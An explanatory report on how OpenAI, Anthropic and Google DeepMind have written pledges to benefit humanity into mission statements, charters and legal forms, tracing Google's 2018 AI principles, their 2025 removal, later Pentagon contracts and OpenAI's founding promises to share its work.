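# The founding charters of AI labs and their pledges to benefit all humanity

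## What a mission statement, a charter and a legal purpose each commit a company to

Several companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have promised in writing that their technology will benefit humanity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with that aim. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has had a version of it in its incorporation papers since 2021. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has one on its website. The three promises differ in wording and, more importantly, in legal force, though people often quote them as if they were the same. Google could drop its sentence at any time, while OpenAI would have to give California's attorney general three weeks' notice before dropping its own.

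A mission statement is a company's public statement of its purpose. It becomes legally binding only when a legal document repeats it and someone has the right to enforce that document in court.

### The three wordings

OpenAI's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The OpenAI Charter, a policy document published in April 2018, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind says its mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

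The law professor Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, finds the companies' aspirations remarkably similar at a high level. Their commitments differ slightly in detail. OpenAI promises an outcome, whoever brings it about, and under its Charter the mission also counts as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise a way of working, with humanity's benefit as its goal. Only OpenAI's mission statement includes the word "all". The other two would arguably still hold if humanity as a whole grew richer while many people gained nothing or lost their livelihoods. However, OpenAI's promise is about AGI, so read strictly it excludes every product below that threshold, whereas Anthropic's "advanced AI" sets no such threshold.

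Lévesque quotes another line of OpenAI's Charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, as a director must for shareholders or a trustee for a charity's purpose. But the Charter is not a legal document, and it gives nobody a right to sue. Whether OpenAI's directors owe such a duty depends on the law governing the entity whose board they sit on.

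### What "benefit" can mean

A promise of broad benefit can refer to at least four different things:

- wide access, so that people everywhere can use the technology, cheaply or for free;
- shared wealth, so that the money it earns reaches people who own no part of the company;
- openly shared work, so that outsiders can read the research, or download the models and build on them;
- power that is not concentrated, so that no company, government or small group can use the technology to dominate everyone else.

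OpenAI has at different times promised to share access to AI, to share the wealth it creates and to keep it from concentrating power. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Willison (2026) collected the mission descriptions from the nonprofit's yearly tax filings. In the 2016 description, OpenAI wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", which could equally mean access or wealth. It also wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities". The Charter commits OpenAI to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI now shares wealth mainly through the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company's stock in October 2025, worth about $130 billion. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) lists "democratization" first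 among five principles, a term that could cover both access and power.

These aims can conflict. Suppose a company releases a model with open weights, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Access widens immediately, but rivals can sell the same model for little more than the cost of the computing, so the company gives up most of what it could have charged. If a charity owns a quarter of the company, its shares are worth less and it has less to give away. A company that keeps its model closed and sells subscriptions earns more but limits access. Managers of either company could cite "benefits all of humanity" in good faith, because the phrase doesn't specify how to weigh one kind of benefit against another.

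That looseness is a large part of why outside experts doubt that such promises constrain companies much. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Public benefit, unlike profit, has no agreed measure, so a board that chooses its own can usually find one on which it is doing well.

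### The documents, from easiest to hardest to change

A promise on a web page commits a company the least, because the company can rewrite it at will. Google DeepMind's mission sentence appears on pages such as *Finding humour in AI*, which promotes a video about AI and creativity, while its About page has a different wording, "working to ensure AI benefits everyone". Putting a slogan in a more formal document does little to strengthen it. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but Ortutay notes that the motto was still not legally binding.

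A tax filing has somewhat more weight. American charities describe their mission each year to the Internal Revenue Service, which can use the description to judge whether they still qualify for tax exemption. Charities write the text themselves, though, and OpenAI changed its description five times between 2016 and 2024. In 2018 it removed the line about openly sharing its plans and capabilities. In the filing for 2024 it kept only the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, and cut the word "safely" and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

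The management scholar Ebrahim, in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, reads the 2024 edit as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. He may be right about the company's priorities, but the surviving sentence had been in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation since at least April 2020, so OpenAI shortened a description without changing its legal purpose. Anthropic has no equivalent record because it is not a charity and, as Willison (2026) points out in a follow-up post, does not have to file such a form each year.

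On its own, a policy charter is as easy to change as a web page, but OpenAI's now has some outside support. When the company reorganized in October 2025, the attorneys general of California, where it is headquartered, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, set conditions for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the company to publish the Charter as the principles by which it will carry out its mission. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not for Private Gain, a coalition of legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, welcomed this requirement but noted that it does not make the Charter's most demanding commitment legally binding. That commitment, to stop competing with and help a rival project under certain conditions, would have to be in the certificate of incorporation, which does not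 include it.

The certificate of incorporation is the legal document that creates a company and states its purpose. To change it, the company must file a formal amendment with the state, which is slower and leaves a record. Anthropic's 2021 certificate committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; later versions replaced that phrase with the "long term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's for-profit company cannot amend the article that states its mission without the nonprofit's written approval, for as long as the nonprofit keeps a special class of shares.

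A contract with a regulator is the hardest commitment to change, because the company cannot alter it alone. The California memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court hears disputes over it. It also requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to any change in the company's mission. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the state time to go to court.

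OpenAI's binding documents have not been the ones that make specific promises to the public. The memorandum covers boards, approvals, meetings and reports, but it does not set a price for access, a share of wealth for the public or a rule about publishing research. OpenAI made its concrete promise to share work openly in a tax form, and it did not need anyone's permission to delete it.

### Four legal forms and who can enforce them

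In *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose*, the legal scholar Tallarita (2024) concludes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that even well-intentioned planners find it hard to commit a company to a social purpose that is both effective and enforceable. Much of the difficulty is about standing, the right to bring a case, which differs a great deal between the four forms that matter here.

| Legal form | Example | Whom directors owe a duty to | Who can sue over it | Who cannot |
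|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Alphabet, Google's parent | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders | Users, workers, the public |
| Nonprofit | OpenAI at its founding | The charitable purpose and its beneficiaries | The attorney general; sometimes directors or people with a special interest | The public at large |
| Public benefit corporation | Anthropic | The company and its shareholders, with a duty to balance other interests | Shareholders with a large enough holding | The people the company promises to benefit |
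| Nonprofit controlling a for-profit | OpenAI since 2019 | Nonprofit directors: the charitable purpose. Company directors: as the company's own form requires | The attorney general, through the nonprofit; shareholders, against the company | The public at large |

Directors of an ordinary company have traditionally had to maximize value for stockholders, according to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public square, refusing his offer would have breached their fiduciary duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Alphabet's directors have the same kind of duty. Shareholders can sue them for neglecting shareholders' interests, but nobody can sue them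 because Google's AI failed to benefit humanity.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its certificate dedicates its assets to a charitable purpose, and its directors may not take a share of the earnings. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court held that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The coalition Not for Private Gain (2025) based its case against OpenAI's reorganization on that ruling in an open letter to the two attorneys general. The coalition reads the ruling to mean that an act that clearly threatens the charitable purpose is *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's powers, and does not bind the charity even if disinterested directors approved it. A charity is also held to its specific purpose, so it may not spend money donated for one cause on another, however worthy.

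A charity's beneficiaries usually cannot sue, so the state sues on their behalf. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California law gives its attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that hold assets in California. Two attorneys general, each elected by the voters of a single state, therefore represent all of humanity and decide for themselves when to sue.

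Delaware created a newer form, the public benefit corporation (PBC), in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company whose certificate must name at least one specific public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the board must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. On its structure page, OpenAI describes a PBC as "required to advance its stated mission". Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside counsel, put it more mildly in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, writing that the form "allows" a board to pursue profit and mission together.

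The statute's opening rule favours OpenAI's reading, since it makes balancing compulsory, but the provisions that follow make the duty much closer to a permission. Directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. They satisfy their duties if a balancing decision is informed, free of personal interest and not so bad that no one of sound judgment would approve it, a test that a board could pass while spending very little on the public benefit. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to strike the balance has not acted in bad faith or breached the duty of loyalty.

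A company can adopt stronger terms than the law requires. Not for Private Gain stressed in a later letter that directors of a public benefit corporation have no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate of incorporation creates one. OpenAI's certificate now creates one for safety and security decisions, in which directors may consider only the mission. Anthropic instead gave the power to elect directors to a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

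The Delaware reporting rules are light too. At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement of the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. The law does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, though the company's certificate or bylaws may. Delaware law therefore does not impose the requirement Ebrahim describes, that a PBC report every year to shareholders and the public. OpenAI must do so only because its memorandum with California requires annual public reports.

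Only shareholders who hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. In October 2025, when OpenAI was unlisted, the Foundation's $130 billion stake implied that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Investors would have needed about $10 billion of stock to sue, compared with $2 million if the company had been listed.

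Not for Private Gain objects that the only people who can sue have strong financial reasons to push the balance towards profit. That is likely true of most of them, but once a PBC is listed, a pension fund or foundation that cares about the mission could fairly easily hold the $2 million of shares needed to sue. Winning would be harder, because the statute requires so little of directors.

In the last form, a nonprofit controls a for-profit company. This form is also used outside AI. A nonprofit institute owns *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, a newspaper that became a PBC in 2016. A nonprofit can have control without holding the largest stake. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, slightly more than the Foundation, but the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors through its special shares. Nonprofit control also gives the public an indirect means of enforcement that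 an ordinary PBC lacks. The attorneys general supervise the nonprofit, so they can step in if its directors appoint people who undermine the mission, or fail to remove them.

How much this matters depends on what the nonprofit controls and who sits on its board. From 2019 to 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit had management-level control, and the charitable purpose outranked profit in every decision. Since the reorganization, it has outranked profit only in decisions about safety and security. All but one of the Foundation's directors also joined the company's board at the outset, and a second was due to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. Those on both boards owe a duty to the charitable purpose as Foundation directors, but as company directors they must, in most matters, balance shareholders' returns with other interests. Ebrahim finds it hard to see how they could oversee themselves.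 The coalition fears that if they come to think mainly as company directors, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire them will mean almost nothing. The attorneys general would then have to bring the challenge that the nonprofit's board had failed to bring.

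## DeepMind's conditions of sale and Google's AI principles

Google DeepMind's promise to benefit humanity has less legal force than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because the laboratory belongs to an ordinary company. Its founders tried to change that, first by setting conditions when they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, and later by negotiating for years for a separate legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2018 Google also published a list of AI uses that it ruled out, including weapons. Nothing obliged the company to keep the list, and Google removed it in February 2025.

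### The conditions of 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million, and early investors such as Peter Thiel made a 5,000% return, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019). Besides money, the founders reportedly asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology and a commitment that Google would not put it to military use.

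There is good evidence that Google agreed to an ethics board. Efrati (2014) reported the agreement in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*. The companies did not confirm it at the time, but senior DeepMind staff later did, according to a Guardian article reposted as *Deep Mind* (2018).

There is less evidence for the military condition. Neither company has published the sale contract. In an interview after Google revised its AI principles in 2025, a journalist told Hassabis that he had signed a contract in 2014 ruling out military use. Hassabis denied having compromised, but he did not dispute that the contract existed. Turner (2026), in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, reproduces the exchange and calls the condition an explicit promise. Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until 2026, was not present at the sale. Hassabis's answer makes it likely that Google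 promised something of the kind. Without the contract's text, outsiders can't tell how long the promise was meant to last, or whether it covered only what DeepMind had built by 2014.

DeepMind would not say who sat on the ethics board, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. The Guardian asked repeatedly and had received one answer on the record by the time of the article reposted as *Deep Mind*. Defending this silence, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom told The Guardian that the board was meant for long-term issues, so it was more important to set it up well than quickly. He also said he knew of no other small company that had obtained such a mechanism from a large buyer. The board's long-term focus could explain why it had little to report in its first years, but DeepMind could still have named its members.

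*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that by 2021 the plan was for an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives to review DeepMind's work. If so, the people checking how Google used the technology would mostly have been Google's own managers.

### The attempt to win a separate structure

DeepMind's leaders relied on the board but also proposed other ways to loosen Google's control during negotiations after the sale. Singh mentions a partial spinout, which would have made DeepMind a separate company in which Google kept a stake, and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. Turner describes a plan for a semi-independent board.

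Their reason was that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson, as summarized by The Verge and reproduced by Techyes. OpenAI was founded in 2015 out of the same worry, as a counterweight to Google.

A partial spinout would have limited Google's power only if someone other than Google had appointed most of the board. A nonprofit structure would have protected the mission more, since DeepMind's directors would have answered to its stated purpose instead of to Google. Google would then have been funding a laboratory whose results it could not own. Google told DeepMind that the idea made no sense given how much money it had already put in, according to The Verge, as quoted in the forum post *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over.

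DeepMind therefore remained a British company owned by Google's parent. In its 2022 accounts, DeepMind gave its mission as "to solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity", but a mission in an annual report does not set directors' legal duties. In the 2024 accounts, DeepMind's directors said they intended to promote "the long-term success of the Company", the duty that section 172 of the Companies Act imposes. By default, that means success for the benefit of the shareholders. The same section requires directors to pursue other purposes if the company's constitution includes them, so DeepMind could have had a legally binding mission if its owner had agreed.

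### What a laboratory gives up when it is sold

Before the sale, DeepMind's founders could refuse Google's offer. Efrati reported that Facebook had also wanted the company, so they had another potential buyer if Google rejected their terms.

After the sale, Google owned DeepMind's shares, which gave it the power to appoint directors and approve any new structure. It also funded DeepMind. The turnover in DeepMind's 2022 accounts consists of payments from other companies in the group for research and development, and by 2024 DeepMind was relying on those companies for specialist staff as well. Each year of funding gave Google a stronger argument for refusing to make DeepMind independent. It also made independence riskier for DeepMind, which would have had to find other backers or start selling products.

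Enforcing the 2014 conditions would also have been hard. As a rule, only the parties to a contract can sue over it. The former shareholders had been paid and had little reason to go to court. DeepMind, if it was a party, would have had to sue its own parent.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis became head of the merged laboratory, and Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became its chief scientist. Google DeepMind builds Gemini, the family of models that Google sells to businesses and governments. A promise about DeepMind's technology is difficult to apply to Gemini because both laboratories made it.

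DeepMind's people still had some leverage, because a few of them would be hard to replace. In early 2026 Turner campaigned inside Google DeepMind against a military contract. He thought Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, but might listen to ten of its most valued people, or even to Dean alone. Threatening to quit can work, but people who follow through lose their influence inside the company.

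Hassabis took a different lesson from the failed talks. In Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, which Turner quotes, he says he had wanted safety arrangements that did not depend on trust but came to think they were unrealistic. He thought a governance board would probably make the wrong choice "when it came to the crunch", and that principles written years ahead would draw the lines in the wrong places. So he set out to earn Google's trust and a place "at the table" where it made decisions. Turner replies that a person at the table faces the same hard decisions as a board, but also has shares in the company, friendships with colleagues and less transparency. He also points out that Hassabis came to this view only after Google had turned down the alternative.

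### Project Maven and the 2018 list

Google set its first public limits on military AI in response to a staff revolt. The company had been supplying the Pentagon with AI to analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

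On June 7, 2018, in *AI at Google: our principles*, Google set out seven objectives for its AI, beginning with "Be socially beneficial", and four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, with an exception where Google believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks";
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help others to do so;
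- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies meant for ends that conflict with international law or human rights, as most countries understand them.

Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development" and said it was willing to adapt its approach over time. It also said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

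The weapons item was a firm exclusion, while the item on overall harm let Google weigh the harms and benefits itself. The weapons item ruled out only technology whose principal purpose was injury, which arguably left Google free to sell general computing and AI services to an army. Google signed Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel, in 2021, while the list was in force. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the contract provides AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers.

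Still, Google lost business because of the list. It did not renew its Maven contract, and in 2018 it dropped out of bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. Turner attributes the withdrawal to the principles, though Google also cited missing government certifications at the time. No court or regulator could have forced either decision. Google knew from the petition and the resignations that it might lose staff if it went ahead.

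DeepMind and its founders went further that year by signing a public pledge not to help anyone make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Dean also signed it.

### Why Google removed the list

The list was still on Google's website on January 30, 2025, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025), but it was gone on February 4. Google explained the revision in a blog post by Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. The post, *Responsible AI*, mainly introduced the company's yearly responsibility report and did not mention weapons or surveillance. When Bloomberg asked about the missing passage, a spokesperson sent a link to the post, according to *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025).

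Google gave three reasons for the revision. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Other bodies, including the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, had published frameworks that companies could follow. And there was now a global contest for leadership in AI, which Google believed democracies should win. Google argued that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

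Only the third reason relates to military work. The spread of AI and the growth of common standards might justify rewriting the principles, but they don't explain why a company would need to remove an exclusion for weapons.

Google replaced the list with broad commitments to bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. In the blog post, it kept parts of two of the old items. Google would still assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", and its work would still be consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It dropped the exclusions for weapons and surveillance without replacing them.

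Hassabis later said in the interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", because they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the harm. That fairly describes the first item on the 2018 list but leaves out the weapons item, which did not weigh benefits against harm. Turner argues that a rule to decide each case on its merits is not a principle, because the point of a principle is to commit oneself before a tempting case arises.

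The timing suggests that Google may also have wanted good relations with the new Trump administration. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an article from the news agency AFP, notes that the change came weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration, which Pichai had attended. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, speculated that the company feared the administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, but said he had no inside information. Google also had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government, including antitrust cases against it.

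The next day, the digital rights group EPIC complained in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) that vague language had replaced the commitments Google made in response to the Maven protests, and that Google could now pursue military weapons and surveillance. Neither EPIC nor anyone else outside the company had a right to be consulted about the change.

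### Google's defence work since the change

In May 2025 Google Cloud announced that the Pentagon had authorized a version of its cloud that is cut off from outside networks for secret-level work. Customers could use Gemini at both the secret and top-secret levels, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Two months later Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Biddle obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

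In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had been among the successful ones. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, but records reviewed by Bloomberg and cited by Turner show that an internal ethics review came first. Google evidently still had a process that could stop an obvious weapons project, even without a published rule.

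In late April, Google signed a broader agreement that let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to press reports that Turner reproduces, the contract includes a statement that the system is not meant to be used, and "should not" be used, for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. It also requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, and gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

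The BBC described the wording on surveillance and weapons as limits that require human oversight, according to EconoTimes. Turner considers the wording unenforceable, and the rest of the contract supports his view. Even if "should not" creates some obligation, Google has no veto to enforce it. Google probably couldn't detect a breach either, since classified systems run separately from its own data centres. That also undermines the test that Hassabis described as the heart of the principles, because Google can't judge whether a use does more good than harm if it never learns what the use is.

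According to EconoTimes, Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use policies, and that employees have ways to raise concerns. Its responsibility report for the year (Google, 2026) still describes the company's work as guided by the AI Principles.

### The arguments for and against

Hassabis defended the change in the interview by saying that the world had become "a much more dangerous place", where democratic values were no longer certain to win. If that is right, a laboratory in a democracy could serve humanity by helping its government stay ahead of authoritarian states, even if some of that help is military. He added that working with governments also gives access to regulated fields such as banking and health care.

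Supporters can also point out that Google's refusal would not bind its rivals. On May 1, 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, that had agreed to provide AI for classified networks. Pentagon official Emil Michael said the department would "never again" depend on one AI provider. A company that stays out may therefore lose its influence without depriving the military of much. Turner himself accepts that xAI would have supplied its models whatever Google did.

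Turner answers that Google could have offered to work with the Pentagon on better terms. He drafted a 25-page proposal that would have required a human to control each use of force and barred the government from using Google's AI on bulk data to profile people who were not already under investigation. It would still have allowed missile defence, logistics and most intelligence analysis. Seven senior staff would have reviewed contracts, and each year management would have had to tell all AI employees if it had overruled the reviewers. Hassabis referred the draft to two senior policy staff, but Turner had received no assessment by the time Google signed.

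Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected those terms, so his case depends on what Google would have achieved by walking away. He believes that a company of its size would have encouraged others to hold out by refusing. That is possible, but eight companies had signed by May, and any of the others could have taken Google's share of the work. Turner has the better evidence on the narrower question of what Hassabis achieved by staying involved. The Pentagon contract contains no binding limit of the kind staff had asked for, although the drone withdrawal suggests that internal review sometimes has an effect.

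Staff opposition was smaller than in 2018, or at least less effective, and this time it did not stop the contract. About 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and more than 600 signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified work. Dean and other Google researchers also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. According to a New York Times report cited in Turner's essay, the opposition made some Pentagon officials wary of Google, because they remembered Maven and feared the company might pull out again.

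Resignations followed. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, announced his departure with a complaint that Collins (2026) used as the title of an article, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*. Turner also left. In October the researcher Andreas Kirsch resigned, telling the BBC that Google's oversight of military and classified uses was not meaningful or sufficient. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes the BBC as saying it had spoken to several such workers, though the BBC gave no total.

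Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left the same month, rejected the mission's premise, an objection that would apply even if Google had kept its 2018 list. She had worked on AI to route electricity more efficiently, the sort of project the mission brings to mind. In her resignation letter, which Biddle quotes, she wrote that AI that could "benefit humanity" belonged to "a fantasy world", and that the general-purpose systems companies were racing to build would do more harm than good.

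Lévesque concludes that leading AI companies ultimately choose money over mission when the two conflict. Google's military record fits this conclusion only loosely, because a contract worth at most $200 million is less than a tenth of one percent of Alphabet's yearly revenue. Access to larger government contracts and the goodwill of an administration with power over the company were probably worth far more.

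### AlphaFold and sharing without an obligation

AlphaFold is the best evidence that Google DeepMind can benefit humanity without a binding promise. It is an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. A protein's shape largely determines what it does in the body, and working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In his introduction to *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Manyika describes solving scientific problems as Hassabis's ultimate goal from the start.

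In July 2021 DeepMind published the method and code of AlphaFold 2, and with the European Bioinformatics Institute it opened a free database of predicted structures. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known. Anyone, including drug companies, may use it if they credit the source. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

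The database's release meets the mission as well as anything an AI company has done, judged by wide access and openly shared work. It is also hard to undo, because researchers around the world hold copies that they may lawfully keep and share even if Google takes the database offline. The release did not give the public a share of Google's profits or limit the company's power, and DeepMind never claimed that it would.

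Google had no duty to release any of it. In the 2018 principles, Google promised to share AI knowledge by publishing research and to consider when to make technology available non-commercially, but it could still decide what to share and when. Google also gave up fairly little by sharing in this case. Alphabet announced Isomorphic Labs, its drug discovery company, only in November 2021, after DeepMind had published the code. Once the code was public, Google would have gained little by keeping the remaining structures private, because others with enough computing power could have predicted them too.

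DeepMind and Isomorphic had a business to protect with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, including potential drugs. They announced it in May 2024 without releasing the code, and offered outsiders a free website with a daily limit and a ban on commercial use. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. In November DeepMind released the code, but it provides the trained parameters only to academics who apply, for non-commercial work. Isomorphic, which Hassabis also runs, can use the system commercially and has signed research deals with the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis. If those deals produce new medicines, many patients may benefit, but on terms that the companies set.

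## OpenAI's founding promise to share its work

OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 to share their work, and gave this as a reason for starting a laboratory to rival Google's. They wrote the promise into a public announcement, a certificate of incorporation and an application for tax exemption, but the wording of all three allowed them to withhold work. Within weeks of the announcement, two of the founders agreed privately that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building powerful AI.

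### What the founding documents promised

On December 11, 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that would advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". It would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", because donors would pay for the research. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. They and other backers had pledged $1 billion.

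That figure was Musk's idea. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He offered to cover whatever the other donors did not. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI could stay free from financial pressure only as long as donations covered its costs.

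The announcement's terms on sharing were loose. OpenAI would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, which left them free not to. Its promise to share its patents, "if any", with the world was firmer, but a company can avoid such a commitment by keeping an invention secret instead of patenting it.

For a few days, the announcement also contained a safety condition. The version now on OpenAI's website says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on the day of the launch, reproduced the announcement with the sentence ending "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later. By December 17, a critic was quoting the sentence without "safely", so OpenAI probably cut the word within a week, though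 it is unclear why. The original wording would have made it easier for OpenAI to justify withholding a dangerous system.

OpenAI had filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware three days before the launch. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to California's attorney general, includes a copy. In the certificate, OpenAI gave its specific purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology. It said the technology would benefit the public and that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing software means publishing its code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. The wording made open-sourcing an aim and left OpenAI to judge when it applied.

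The certificate was much stricter about money. It "irrevocably dedicated" OpenAI's property to its charitable purposes and barred any private person from sharing in its income or assets. But the purpose was fairly easy to change, because under the bylaws the directors were the nonprofit's only members and could vote to amend the certificate without asking donors. By April 2020 they had replaced the 2015 text, which mentioned neither AGI nor humanity, with the wording about AGI that Not for Private Gain quotes.

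OpenAI made its most definite promises in the application for tax exemption that it submitted to the Internal Revenue Service in September 2016. *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes the application. OpenAI wrote that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission", and that it would release results on its website and share its software under open source licences. It also said it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies, or for "any role in developing commercial products or equipment".

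Even here, OpenAI promised only to release results regularly, not to release all of them, and it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. The IRS granted the exemption two months later. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the AP that a charity must report any change of plans in its annual tax returns, and that OpenAI had done so. Going into business later was therefore not in itself a breach of what OpenAI had told the IRS.

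### Why many AIs seemed safer than one

The founders had an argument for sharing that went beyond generosity. It can be reconstructed from Musk and Altman's interview with the journalist Steven Levy at the launch, and from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages that became public mainly because Musk later sued the company. It has five steps:

1. People will build advanced AI whatever anyone does. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that stopping it was "almost definitely not" possible, and that someone other than Google should get there first.
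2. A company that has such AI to itself will have too much power. Musk complained in early 2016 of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".
3. If many people have AI of similar strength, the well-meaning majority can restrain the rest.
4. AI is safer as an extension of individual people than as a separate, central intelligence. In the part of the interview that Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread* reproduces, Musk compared it to email and phone apps, which people treat as part of themselves.
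5. A nonprofit can spread AI in this way by giving its work away, because it has no shareholders to enrich.
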